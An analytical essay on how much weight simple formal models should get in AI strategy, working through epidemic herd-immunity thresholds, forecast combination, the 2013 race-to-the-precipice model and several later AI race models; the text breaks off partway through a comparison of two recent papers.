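# How much weight toy models should carry in AI strategy and prioritization

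## What is a toy model, and what would it mean to give one weight?

A toy model is a deliberately simplified formal model that keeps a few variables and leaves out most of what its makers know to matter. Physicists, ecologists and economists routinely use such models, and so do people who work on AI strategy, the study of how AI development may unfold and what governments, companies and donors should do about it. They have built small models of races between rival developers, of AI speeding up its own improvement, and of when advanced AI might arrive. Many of these events lie in the future or can happen only once, so data are scarce, and arguments about prioritization, meaning where money and careers should go, can end up relying heavily on a few equations. People disagree about how much these arguments should rely on them.

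The simplest model of an epidemic is a good example of a toy model. The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. If a fraction v of the population becomes immune, and everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, that average falls to (1 − v) × R0. The outbreak shrinks once the average drops below 1, which happens when v exceeds 1 − 1/R0. This threshold is called the herd immunity level, and it is 60% when R0 is 2.5.

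R0 is a parameter, a number the model takes as input, whereas equal mixing is a structural assumption, a choice about the model's form. Britton, Ball and Trapman (2020) replaced equal mixing in *A mathematical model reveals the influence of population heterogeneity on herd immunity*. They split the population into six age groups that meet one another at different rates. Within each group, they gave half the people a normal number of contacts, a quarter half that number, and the remaining quarter twice that number. They then calculated what share of the population a first wave must infect before a second becomes impossible.

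| Who meets whom | R0 = 2 | R0 = 2.5 | R0 = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 50.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| Differences by age | 46.0% | 55.8% | 62.5% |
| Differences by activity | 37.7% | 46.3% | 52.5% |
| Both | 34.6% | 43.0% | 49.1% |

The most sociable people tend to catch the virus early, so immunity builds up where it blocks the most transmission, and the threshold falls. With R0 at 2.5, dropping the assumption of equal mixing lowers the threshold by about 17 percentage points, which is as much as it changes under equal mixing when R0 goes from 2 to 3.

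Sensitivity analysis means varying the inputs of a model to see which of them change its conclusion. Moving down a column of the table is harder than moving along a row, because someone has to think of another form for the model rather than just another number. Some inputs, such as the lengths of the latent and infectious periods, have no effect on these percentages. Comparing cells can't test an assumption they all share, such as that recovered people stay immune for a long time. If immunity faded quickly, the whole table would be misleading.

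Calibrating a model means choosing its parameters so that it reproduces certain target figures. Britton and colleagues fitted the contact rates between age groups to a survey of social contacts but, by their own account, chose the activity levels arbitrarily, for illustration. The 43% figure depends on both. Readers therefore learn little from the word "calibrated" until they know whether the target was measured or guessed.

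### What a toy model is not

Trend extrapolation extends a measured curve with little or no theory of what causes it. Epidemiologists used both extrapolation and mechanistic models in 2020, and *A simple method to describe the COVID-19 trajectory and dynamics* distinguishes them in the same way: forecasting models fit a curve to the data and extend it, while mechanistic models simulate the process that produces the data. In March 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington released a prominent statistical model of deaths and hospital demand. According to *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling*, its makers were responding to the weaknesses of mechanistic models, most of which could not predict when deaths would peak and decline, or account for people changing their behavior. Early versions of the institute's model also drew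 considerable criticism. Extrapolation works well while the causes behind the curve hold steady, but it is little help in predicting what happens if a policy changes them.

A written scenario describes one path the future could take, often with dates. It can include far more than a toy model, including politics and personalities, but it has no rule for recalculating the ending when a reader changes an early assumption.

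A detailed simulation has too many such rules for anyone to hold in mind. The sociologist Peter Hedström built one of youth unemployment in Stockholm with 87,924 simulated people, whose ages, marital status and work histories came from demographic data. In *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016) place it at the opposite end of a continuum from toy models. They see no sharp boundary between toy models and others, only degrees of simplicity and, separately, degrees of idealization.

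Expert judgment is an informed person's overall estimate, made without an explicit formula. Epstein (2008) doubts that it differs in kind from modeling. *Why Model?* argues that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war would unfold is running an implicit model, whose assumptions nobody has written down or tested for consistency. That seems right, but an implicit model can also draw on knowledge that the expert could not put into equations, which is the usual reason for consulting one.

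Economists sort their models by purpose. Olivier Blanchard, in a passage that Brad DeLong reproduces in Equitable Growth's *There Is an Old Joke About Economists, Keys, and Lampposts*, says toy models are for "a quick first pass at some question" or for presenting the essence of a more complicated model's answer. He says policy models should fit the data and capture the effects of past policies, while forecasting models need only forecast well. Machine-learning researchers use the phrase "toy model" differently. In *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* (2026), Liu uses it for any study in which the neural network, the data or both are simple. Liu also reports a complaint that applies equally to models of AI strategy, which is that what holds in the toy model may fail in the real system or hold there for entirely different reasons. Liu's remedy is to move from the simple case toward the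 real one by changing one feature at a time, as the epidemic table does.

Philosophers have asked how a model that everyone knows to be false can teach anything. Reutlinger and colleagues answer by separating toy models that sit inside a well-confirmed theory from those that stand alone. A model of the Sun and a single planet is false, but the modeler can use Newtonian mechanics to add the other planets and calculate how much difference they make. A modeler has no such theory for estimating the errors of a stand-alone model, and some of these models yield only what Reutlinger and colleagues call "how-possibly" understanding, an account of how something could happen with no assurance that it did happen that way. No theory as well confirmed as Newton's covers AI races or the returns to AI research, so toy models in AI strategy stand alone in this sense.

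### Five jobs for a model

A model can do at least five jobs in a decision, and evidence that qualifies it for one may be worthless for another.

- It can supply a number, such as the share of people who must become immune. This asks the most of it. The structure has to be close to right and the parameters well measured, and the best evidence of both is a run of correct predictions about data that the modeler had not seen. Britton and colleagues decline this job for their own 43%, which they offer as an illustration and not "even a best estimate".
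- It can give the direction of an effect. The numbers may then be well off, provided the sign survives when someone swaps the doubtful assumptions for other plausible ones. A conclusion that passes this test is a robust result. Unequal mixing lowers the threshold in all nine cells of the table that include it, and Britton and colleagues expect most further differences between people, such as household size or living in a city, to lower it more.
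- It can show that an outcome is possible. The economist Thomas Schelling placed two groups of agents at random on a grid and let each agent move if fewer than about 30% of its neighbors were of its own color. Segregated neighborhoods formed within a few steps, even though the agents would have preferred mixed ones. This refutes the claim that segregation must come from strong racial hostility, and the refutation needs only a sound derivation from assumptions that are not absurd. It leaves open whether Detroit or Chicago became segregated in this way, and how often any city does.
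- It can name variables to measure. Epstein's example is Maxwell's electromagnetic theory, from which physicists deduced that radio waves exist before anyone went looking for them. In the epidemic model, differences in activity lower the threshold far more than differences in age do, so a survey of how widely contacts vary among people of the same age would be worth paying for. A model can do this job while being wrong about nearly everything else, as long as the variable proves to matter. It will never point to a variable that it omits.
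- It can open reasoning to inspection. Once the assumptions are on paper, a critic can find the one to reject and see what follows from rejecting it. Here the model needs to be clear, and it needs critics who take the trouble. It does not need to be true.

Reasons to trust a model at the bottom of this list do not justify trusting it at the top. For example, the clarity a model brings to an argument is not evidence that its number is right.

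### A formula for weight

The weight of a model is how far its output should move a belief or a decision from where it would otherwise stand. When the output is a number, statistics offers a simple rule. Suppose an expert's judgment and a model give independent, unbiased estimates of the same quantity. Let J be the error variance of the judgment (the square of its standard error) and M the error variance of the model. If the model gets a share w in the combined estimate and the judgment gets 1 − w, the combined error variance is w²M + (1 − w)²J. The share that makes this as small as possible is

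w = J / (J + M).

This is the two-forecast case of a result that *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger.

Suppose an expert judges that a milestone is 10 years away, with a standard error of 5 years, and a model puts it 3 years away, with a standard error of 10. Then J is 25, M is 100, and the model's share is 25/125, or 0.2. The combined estimate is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.6 years. Even with twice the expert's standard error, the model contributes modestly, moving the estimate by 1.4 years out of a possible 7 and reducing the standard error from 5 years to about 4.5.

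The result depends on M, which must cover both error in the model's parameters and the chance that its structure is wrong. A modeler can estimate the parameter error by varying the parameters over their plausible ranges and recording how much the answer moves. Suppose this gives a standard error of 4 years. Using that error alone would make M 16, raise the model's share to 0.61, and lower the combined estimate to 5.7 years. But no calculation inside the model can supply the structural part of M. In this example, it would take a structural error of about 9 years, more than twice the parameter error, to raise M from 16 back to 100.

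Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make the same point about probabilities. A calculation yields the probability of an event given that the argument behind the calculation is sound, and no argument can fully allow for its own flaws. If X is the event and A stands for "the argument is sound", then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

A report might estimate the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flawed argument, which the report left out. This correction matters most when the estimate is extreme. If a sound argument would give 10%, a small chance of error barely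 changes the result.

Estimating structural error requires evidence from outside the model, either its past predictions, if there are any, or rival models of the same thing. The epidemic table is a small example of comparing rival models, with results ranging from 43% to 60% at the same value of R0. Even this range is probably too narrow, since all the versions assume lasting immunity.

The other demanding condition is that the two errors are independent. If they tend to go the same way, the model adds less than the formula implies. With a correlation of 0.3 between them, the model's best share in the example drops from 0.2 to about 0.1. The best share turns negative when the correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard error to the larger, which is 0.5 here (Kim, Byun and colleagues, 2026, *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*). Such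 correlation is plausible whenever the expert who makes the judgment also chose the model's inputs.

In practice nobody knows J and M exactly. Wang and colleagues report that plain averages often beat cleverly weighted ones, and Kim and colleagues explain that a weight estimated from a short record is uncertain, which adds error to the combination. Even so, a toy model doesn't deserve half the weight by default. In the example, a plain average of the two estimates gives 6.5 years with a standard error of about 5.6, which is worse than ignoring the model. Equal weighting improves on judgment alone only if M is less than three times J. Most toy models of AI have no long record from which to check this, so the formula cannot determine how much weight a model deserves. It is still useful because anyone who uses it to propose a weight has to say how wrong they think the model could be and what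 they are comparing it with.

There are three competing views of how to use toy models in AI strategy. The first is that they should guide how resources are allocated, so that money and careers shift when a model's results favor one use over another. The second is that they should only generate hypotheses, by suggesting mechanisms to test and quantities to measure, and that their numbers shouldn't be used to set budgets. The third and most skeptical is that decision-makers should give them less weight than expert judgment and empirical trends, and little weight where they conflict with those sources.

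## What did the race-to-the-precipice model show?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a much-cited toy model in AI strategy. Several developers race to build the first advanced AI, and each can get ahead by skimping on safety. The paper assumes that the first AI would be very powerful, and examines what makes the race more or less likely to end in disaster.

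The model has n teams. Each has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets a utility of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

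The parameter µ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping all precautions raises a team's score by 1, while differences in capability can be as large as µ. A reckless team can therefore make up for almost any lack of capability when µ is small, but capability mostly decides the race when µ is large.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the teams end up in a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. They suggest that real teams could get there gradually, with each team cutting its safety a little in response to the others' cuts. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and all the teams may prefer a different set of choices even if none can do better by changing course alone.

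### When nobody knows who is ahead

In the simplest version of the model, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

The teams are then in the same position, so it makes sense to look for an equilibrium in which they all choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε.

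- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. The cut changes the result only if the team would otherwise have lost by less than ε, and such close finishes are rarer when capabilities are more spread out.
- Winning gives the team an expected utility of s, and losing gives it s(1 − e), so winning is worth se more than losing. The gain from the cut is therefore about ε × se/µ.
- If the team would have won anyway, the cut just adds ε to the risk of disaster. This happens with probability 1/n, so the cost is ε/n.

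In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so se/µ = 1/n, which gives

s = µ/(en).

This holds when µ is below en, and the risk of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en). When µ is en or more, cutting safety isn't worthwhile even at s = 1, so the teams take full precautions.

With five teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60%. A team's expected utility is its one-in-five chance of winning times 0.4, or 0.08. If all five took full precautions, each would get 0.2. But a team that then cut its safety by 0.01 would gain about 0.005 from its better chance of winning and lose only about 0.002 from the added risk, so all five taking full precautions is not an equilibrium.

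### When teams know more

With private information, each team knows its own capability x but not anyone else's. A weak team seldom wins, so taking extra risk seldom costs it anything, and it cuts its safety further than a strong team does. Write D for 1 + e(n − 1). In equilibrium a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/D, or 1 if x is larger than D, and the most capable team always wins. Averaging over the winner's possible capabilities gives a disaster risk of

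1 − nµ/((n + 1)D) when µ < D, and Dⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) otherwise.

With public information, every team knows every capability. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability over the runner-up. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by going below s − Δ, so winning would give it at most s − Δ. Losing gives it (1 − e)s. Overtaking is therefore not worth it as long as s is no more than Δ/e, and the leader can safely go up to that level, or to 1 if Δ is at least e. Averaging over the possible leads gives a risk of

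1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) when µ < e, with an extra (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) when µ ≥ e.

These formulas give the following risks of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity e | µ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60.0% | 66.7% | 67.2% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50.0% | 77.8% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4.7% | 12.0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4.0% | 26.5% |

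The top row illustrates the result that made the model well known, which is that risk can rise as teams learn more. Two teams that know neither their own capability nor the other's take full precautions. If each learns its own capability, the risk is 33%, and if each also learns the other's, it is 42%.

Private and public information are dangerous for different reasons. With private information, a team takes risks if its own capability is low. Since the most capable team wins, the winner takes risks only if every team's capability is low, and with n teams the probability of this shrinks in proportion to 1/µⁿ. With public information, the winner takes risks if the runner-up is close behind, however capable they are, and the probability of a close race shrinks only in proportion to 1/µ. For example, with two teams, e = 1 and µ = 10, the risk is 1.3% with private information and 9.7% with public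 information.

### Where the results reverse

Armstrong and colleagues write in their abstract that the danger increases the more the teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. In the third row of the table, however, telling the teams each other's capabilities lowers the risk from 78% to 67%. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in the body of the report that public information can be safer than private when µ and e are both low.

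The exception is broad. For any number of teams, public information is safer than private whenever µ is below e and e is below 1. With two teams and e = 0.5, it remains safer until µ reaches 5/3, when the risk under each has fallen to 27%. This is because, when e = 0.5, a leader with public information takes full precautions once its lead reaches 0.5, while a team with private information does so only if its capability reaches 1.5, which is impossible if µ is 0.5.

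The difference is extreme when enmity is very low. With two teams, µ = 0.5 and e = 0.01, so that the teams hardly mind losing, the risk is 2% with public information and 67% with private information. The teams accept the 67% risk in the model because their equilibrium scores are so close together that a tiny cut in safety takes a team past a wide range of possible rivals. It's hard to believe that real developers would behave this way, and a reader who saw only the headline result wouldn't know that the model implies it.

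Adding teams can also reduce the risk. In the last two rows of the table, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0% with private information, but more than doubles it with public information. With private information, a highly capable team wins and is careful, and adding teams makes it more likely that at least one is highly capable. This reversal matters less than the one about information, because at e = 0.5 it appears only when µ is above about 3.8, where the risk with two teams is already only about 5%.

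Some conclusions hold for every parameter value the model allows. Lowering enmity or raising µ never makes the race more dangerous, and having no information is always at least as safe as having either kind. These are better candidates for robust results than "information is dangerous" or "fewer teams are safer", but so far they have been shown to hold only when the parameter values change, and changing the structural assumptions would be a harder test.

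### What the model assumes

The most important assumption is that teams gain speed by skimping on safety, at a fixed rate of one unit of score for each unit of safety given up. Armstrong and colleagues give no evidence for this. Given that assumption and a large prize for finishing first, it is unsurprising that competing teams cut corners. The equilibrium analysis also shows how much safety they give up, the threshold at µ = en above which uninformed teams stop cutting corners, and the effect of information, which few people would have guessed.

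In the model, the team with the higher score also always wins and takes everything, however small its lead. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) finds that public information is more dangerous than private information only when small leads are highly decisive. Only the winner's precautions affect the risk, so a losing team can't cause a disaster.

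In the model, the race happens only once. Teams choose their safety levels and then find out who won, so they can't build a reputation, punish a rival for cutting corners, or slow down after an accident. The model also leaves out regulators, courts that could hold a developer liable, and customers who might prefer a safer product.

Armstrong and colleagues don't explain how anyone could measure µ or e, so the model can't be used to estimate the real risk. It also makes no numerical prediction that events up to late 2026 could have confirmed or refuted. It does show that, under its assumptions, giving competitors more information can make a race more dangerous. Anyone who believes this can never happen has to give up that belief or reject one of the assumptions.

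### The advice

Armstrong and colleagues think people can do little about µ, since the technology largely determines it, but they suggest directing research toward approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage. They recommend reducing enmity by building trust between nations and groups, sharing technologies, agreeing on common aims and merging into joint projects. With enough coordination, teams might also agree to leave the Nash equilibrium when the situation is especially dangerous.

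"Racing to the Precipice" says that encouraging groups to merge is the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. It mentions the opposite policy, dividing teams, as useful only in very specific situations, and even then the new teams would somehow have to forget each other's capabilities. The model represents a merger crudely, by removing a team from the race without making the merged team more capable, although combining talent and computers presumably would. More teams can be safer in the model only because they provide extra chances of producing a strong winner, so that finding depends on this simplification.

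"Racing to the Precipice" suggests encouraging teams to share what they know when µ and enmity are both low, an exception its abstract leaves out, and to guard it when either is higher. It says outsiders would probably have limited control over how much teams share, and it warns that secrecy can undermine the trust that agreements need. Its recommendations on secrecy and agreements can therefore conflict, and the model can't settle which should take priority because it treats enmity (e) as a fixed number that secrecy doesn't affect.

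Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman make the modest overall claim that the model and its variants "may be of use in planning and regulating" AI and other disruptive technologies. They were more cautious still when they published *Racing to the precipice* in the journal *AI & Society* (2016), adding a sentence to the abstract that says the results point the way to safer development if they persist in more realistic models.

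### What others took from it

The model reached a much wider audience through Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which presents it in a box with graphs for two and five teams but leaves out the exceptions. Bostrom writes that more competitors mean more risk in every scenario, and that in these models information is undoubtedly harmful in expectation. The first claim fails at µ = 10, the upper end of the book's graphs, where the formulas give a risk of 1.3% for two teams and 0.5% for five with private information and e = 1. The second claim is correct at e = 1 but fails at lower enmity when µ is small.

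Bostrom also describes a worst case in which all teams are equally capable and therefore spend nothing on safety. *Superintelligence 28*, a 2015 post for an online reading group on the book, points out, however, that in many such models competition leaves less safety than people would want without eliminating it, because a team that spends nothing on safety wins a world that is worth nothing. This holds in the race-to-the-precipice model whenever capabilities differ.

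The same post includes comments by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who thought the model was probably too simple to fit reality and was mainly useful for probing assumptions and inspiring richer models. Brundage particularly questioned the trade-off between safety and capability. Safety work might help a company compete if customers reward responsible companies, or if AI systems need long and close interaction with people. One reader replied that this doesn't change where effort should go, because most of the value lies in fixing situations where incentives are bad. That is a reasonable argument for studying the pessimistic case, but it isn't a reason to think that case is likely.

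Brundage later co-wrote a more careful application of the model, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019). The paper cites the model for the idea of a race to the bottom, in which one company's cut in safety gives the others a reason to cut theirs, and then adds much of what the model leaves out. Market forces, liability law and regulation give companies reasons to make safe products, and probably explain why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. Companies that enter a market late sometimes do better than those that enter first. AI development may have no finish line, and companies that deal with each other repeatedly find it easier to cooperate than players in a one-shot game. Askell and colleagues say they analyze more pessimistic scenarios, in which the first mover has at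 least a moderate advantage.

Even Askell and colleagues leave out one condition. They cite the model for the conclusion that frontrunners take more risks when they have a close competitor, but this holds only when teams know each other's capabilities. A team that doesn't know its rivals' capabilities can't respond to how close they are. Askell and colleagues also quote OpenAI's 2018 commitment to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. The commitment resembles the advice to merge, but they don't link it to the model.

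*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) used the model to evaluate a policy. Under a windfall clause, AI companies promise to donate a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes. This makes losing the race less bad for a company, which in the model amounts to lower enmity. Suppose two companies with e = 1 and µ = 2 each pledge half of the prize, and value donated money at 60% of money they keep. Under the paper's formulas, effective enmity falls to 0.625. With public information, the risk of disaster falls from 42% to 28%, and each company's expected payoff rises from 0.29 to 0.40, even though the winner gives away half the prize.

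Bova and colleagues acknowledge that they inherit the model's assumptions. They suggest that, because the model is so simple, their main conclusions may hold in a wide family of similar models. Simplicity is weak evidence for this, since a simple model may omit a factor that would overturn its result. The direction of enmity's effect is better supported than its size, because lower enmity reduces the risk throughout the model.

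The model is still a standard reference. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) all cite it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which argues that racing is in no country's interest, lists the model among works arguing that racing sacrifices some safety for a competitive advantage. The model does imply that teams would make this sacrifice if cutting safety made them faster, but Armstrong and colleagues assumed this speed advantage and its size.

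## Which conclusions of race models survive a change of assumptions?

Later models drop some of the structural assumptions of the race-to-the-precipice model and keep others, so comparing them is a harder test of its conclusions than varying µ and e. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents one of the newest and most detailed of these models and applies it to a real agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026.

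### Three labs, a shared hazard and a prize

Gan models the "takeoff", the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a share of its compute for capability research and keeps it constant throughout. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest serves customers. Faster research ends the takeoff sooner but leaves less time to build up the safety knowledge that lowers the danger at every later stage. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them.

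A lab's expected payoff is

U = e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B).

The first factor is the chance of surviving the takeoff, where H is the cumulative hazard averaged over the labs. The second discounts the payoff at a rate r of 0.25% a month over the T months the lab takes. In the last factor, B is what every surviving lab keeps, and p is the lab's chance of winning a commercial prize Π. Each month of head start multiplies the lab's odds against a rival by e^κ. Gan calls κ the contest sensitivity and sets it at 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5.

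Suppose one of three labs is considering delaying for another month. Let V be how much cumulative hazard would fall if all three delayed that long.

- One lab's delay lowers the shared hazard by only V/3.
- The delay costs the lab 0.25% of its payoff through discounting.
- It costs another 2.5% through worse odds of winning the prize, which makes up half of the industry's value.

The lab therefore accepts the delay only if V/3 is at least 2.75%, which means V must be at least 8.25%. A common rule delays all three labs together, so the hazard falls by the full V and no lab's odds change. Delay is then worthwhile whenever V is above 0.25%. The gap between these two thresholds produces the paper's main results.

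| | Research share | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Labs that use 0.06% of their compute for research finish within six years only because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months whatever they do, which gives each lab almost 2,900 times its starting compute by month 69. The common rule is also best for the labs rather than for society, since it ignores customers and everyone else a catastrophe would harm.

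### What went into the calibration

The top row of the table is an input. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a worked example with three companies, an 18-month takeoff and a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed. Gan adopts those figures, sets the research share at 50%, and solves for the κ that makes racing labs choose that share. The labs finish in 18 months because Gan picked κ to get that result. Gan says so openly and describes the numbers as a scenario, not estimates.

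The model's own contribution is the contrast between racing and a common rule, and an account of what drives the race. If Gan removes the contest first, 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between the two disappears. If the labs first start counting all the hazard their own research adds, removing the contest then closes only 39% of the gap. The contest's average share is 65%. If Gan instead assumes a full-speed probability of 25%, that average falls to 44%, so the contest is no longer the larger of the two causes. Under that assumption, Gan's formula for arrival dates puts the common-rule takeoff at about 48 months instead of 69. Changing the racing takeoff to anything between 9 and 36 months matters less, since the common-rule takeoff stays between 63 and 84 months. In all these cases, racing labs go much faster than they would under a common rule.

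No value of κ makes labs choose a 50% share if the full-speed takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, or if the full-speed probability of catastrophe is below about 11.8%. Both cases are plausible. Gan cites published forecasts whose median takeoffs run from 9 to 18 months, and surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10%, though a probability that assumes a full-speed takeoff should be higher than a general one. When the hazard is low, delay adds so little safety that labs would choose more than 50% even without a prize. When the takeoff is short, moving faster reduces the labs' exposure to danger so much that, with κ at its usual value, they put everything except the safety share into research. The labs still race in both cases, but nobody can infer the strength of the contest from a 50% share.

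### Rivalry and the number of rivals

In most of these models, risk rises with the importance of winning. Halving κ in Gan's model lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, and doubling it raises the probability to 81%. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the 2013 model, so that a better score improves a state's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much a lead matters. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of victory when decisiveness is 1, and 99% when it is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Risk also rises when the loser's technology can cause a disaster too, which the 2013 model excludes.

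Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model states that can wait and learn before they deploy a risky technology. They find that enmity either raises the risk or has no effect. A closer race can raise or lower the risk, depending on the level of enmity. If enmity is moderate, a state that is behind holds back, and the danger grows as it catches up. When enmity is high, a state that is only somewhat behind cuts corners because it has no other way to win, and the danger falls as it catches up. Human players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) likewise chose unsafe development more often when they were behind.

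Even the effect of enmity has an exception, which follows from the formulas in Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In the model, two firms continuously adjust their speed between a pause and full speed, and each sees the other's progress immediately. Safety advances at a fixed fraction g of full speed. While the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike, at a constant rate λ in the simplest version. A firm's capability raises its own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β, and β is the model's closest counterpart to enmity.

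Suppose both firms are keeping pace with safety and one starts racing. It gains no lead, because its rival immediately does the same, but both firms' profits now grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard λ is at least that large, the extra growth isn't worth the danger, and mutual restraint is an equilibrium. A larger β makes this condition easier to meet, because firms gain little from racing together when each one's progress mostly cancels the other's. With α = 2 and g = 0.5, raising β from 0.5 to 1.5 lowers the hazard needed for restraint from 0.75 to 0.25. Restraint still isn't guaranteed, because mutual racing is also an equilibrium until λ exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 1 in this example.

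The evidence on the number of competitors is thinner, because the other models in this comparison have only two players. In Gan's model, labs put 11% of their compute into research when there are two of them, 50% when there are three, and 95% when there are four. The probability of catastrophe is 53%, 75% and 81% respectively. These figures assume that a fixed total hazard is divided among the labs. If each lab instead adds its own fixed hazard, the incentive to win the prize is strongest with three labs, and each lab's research share can fall beyond that, but total risk still rises with the number of labs in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five. Gan also reports that in a 2026 working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, developers shift resources toward speed when a fixed pool is divided among more of them. The main exception is still the 2013 model, where extra teams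 can reduce risk if each knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal.

### Information about rivals

The models disagree most about information, partly because they are about different kinds of it.

In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, information means knowing a rival's capability before making a single choice about safety. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. The first effect is stronger when luck plays a large part, so public information is more dangerous than private only in highly decisive races, where luck matters little. The race in the 2013 model is as decisive as possible, so its conclusion about the danger of information depends heavily on that assumption.

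In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, restraint can depend on knowing what a rival is doing now. In one version, a firm sees its rival's models only when the rival deploys them, after a fixed lag. A firm that departs from a shared pace can then race unseen for the length of the lag and keep the lead it builds. This delay makes restraint harder to sustain only at intermediate levels of risk, because restraint fails even with a very short lag when the risk is low enough and can survive any lag when it is high enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten the lag.

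Gan studies a more radical case, in which every lab publishes its capability findings at once, so no lab can get ahead. Each lab's research also speeds up all the others equally, so a lab that goes faster brings the whole extra hazard on itself. The hurdle for delay falls from 8.25% to 0.25%, and the labs slow to the pace of the common rule. This result requires complete and immediate publication. Any lag gives the publisher a head start, and private research brings the race back. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out. The result is about giving technology away and has little bearing on whether a lab should reveal how capable its models are.

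The 2013 advice to guard information therefore doesn't hold in these models. It applies best when a small lead decides the race and companies can't respond to what they learn. The case for openness is stronger if companies can observe each other and adjust.

### Does safety research lower total risk?

Stafford and colleagues show that making a technology safer can increase the danger. In their model, a state that deploys can choose a powerful, risky version of the technology or a weaker, safer one. Suppose the risky version has a 30% chance of causing disaster and the safe one 5%, and that both states would choose the safe one. Research that cuts the 30% to 20% may tempt them to switch, and the risk then rises from 5% to 20%. Once the technology is safe enough, further improvements reduce the total risk. That point comes sooner when enmity is high, because bitter rivals need less encouragement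 to use the risky version.

Gan finds a weaker form of the same effect. If every lab raises its safety share from 5% to 25%, racing labs respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%, but the probability of catastrophe still falls from 75% to 54%. If safety research becomes more productive instead, the faster race cancels 26% to 34% of the benefit.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain. A firm that limits its capability growth to the pace of safety gives up less growth when safety moves quickly, so it has less reason to race ahead. But safety progress alone doesn't remove the racing equilibrium, even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

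Safety research lowers risk in most of these cases, but by less than it would if developers didn't react. It raises risk only when developers are avoiding a dangerous option and the research makes that option just attractive enough to use. We would need empirical evidence from outside these models to know whether AI developers are in that situation.

### Is racing the only rational choice?

Two recent papers reach opposite conclusions from models that both have two players, a large advantage for the winner and a catastrophe that harms everyone. Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that rational players will race however bad the catastrophe would be.

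In Roussel and colleagues' model, each state either pauses or races. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, and if a pausing state wins, there is none. Let C be the cost of catastrophe, measured against a benefit of 1 from winning safely. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with the paper's lower level of technological uncertainty, its formulas give these results:

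- If C is below about 1.6, each state does better by racing whatever the other does.
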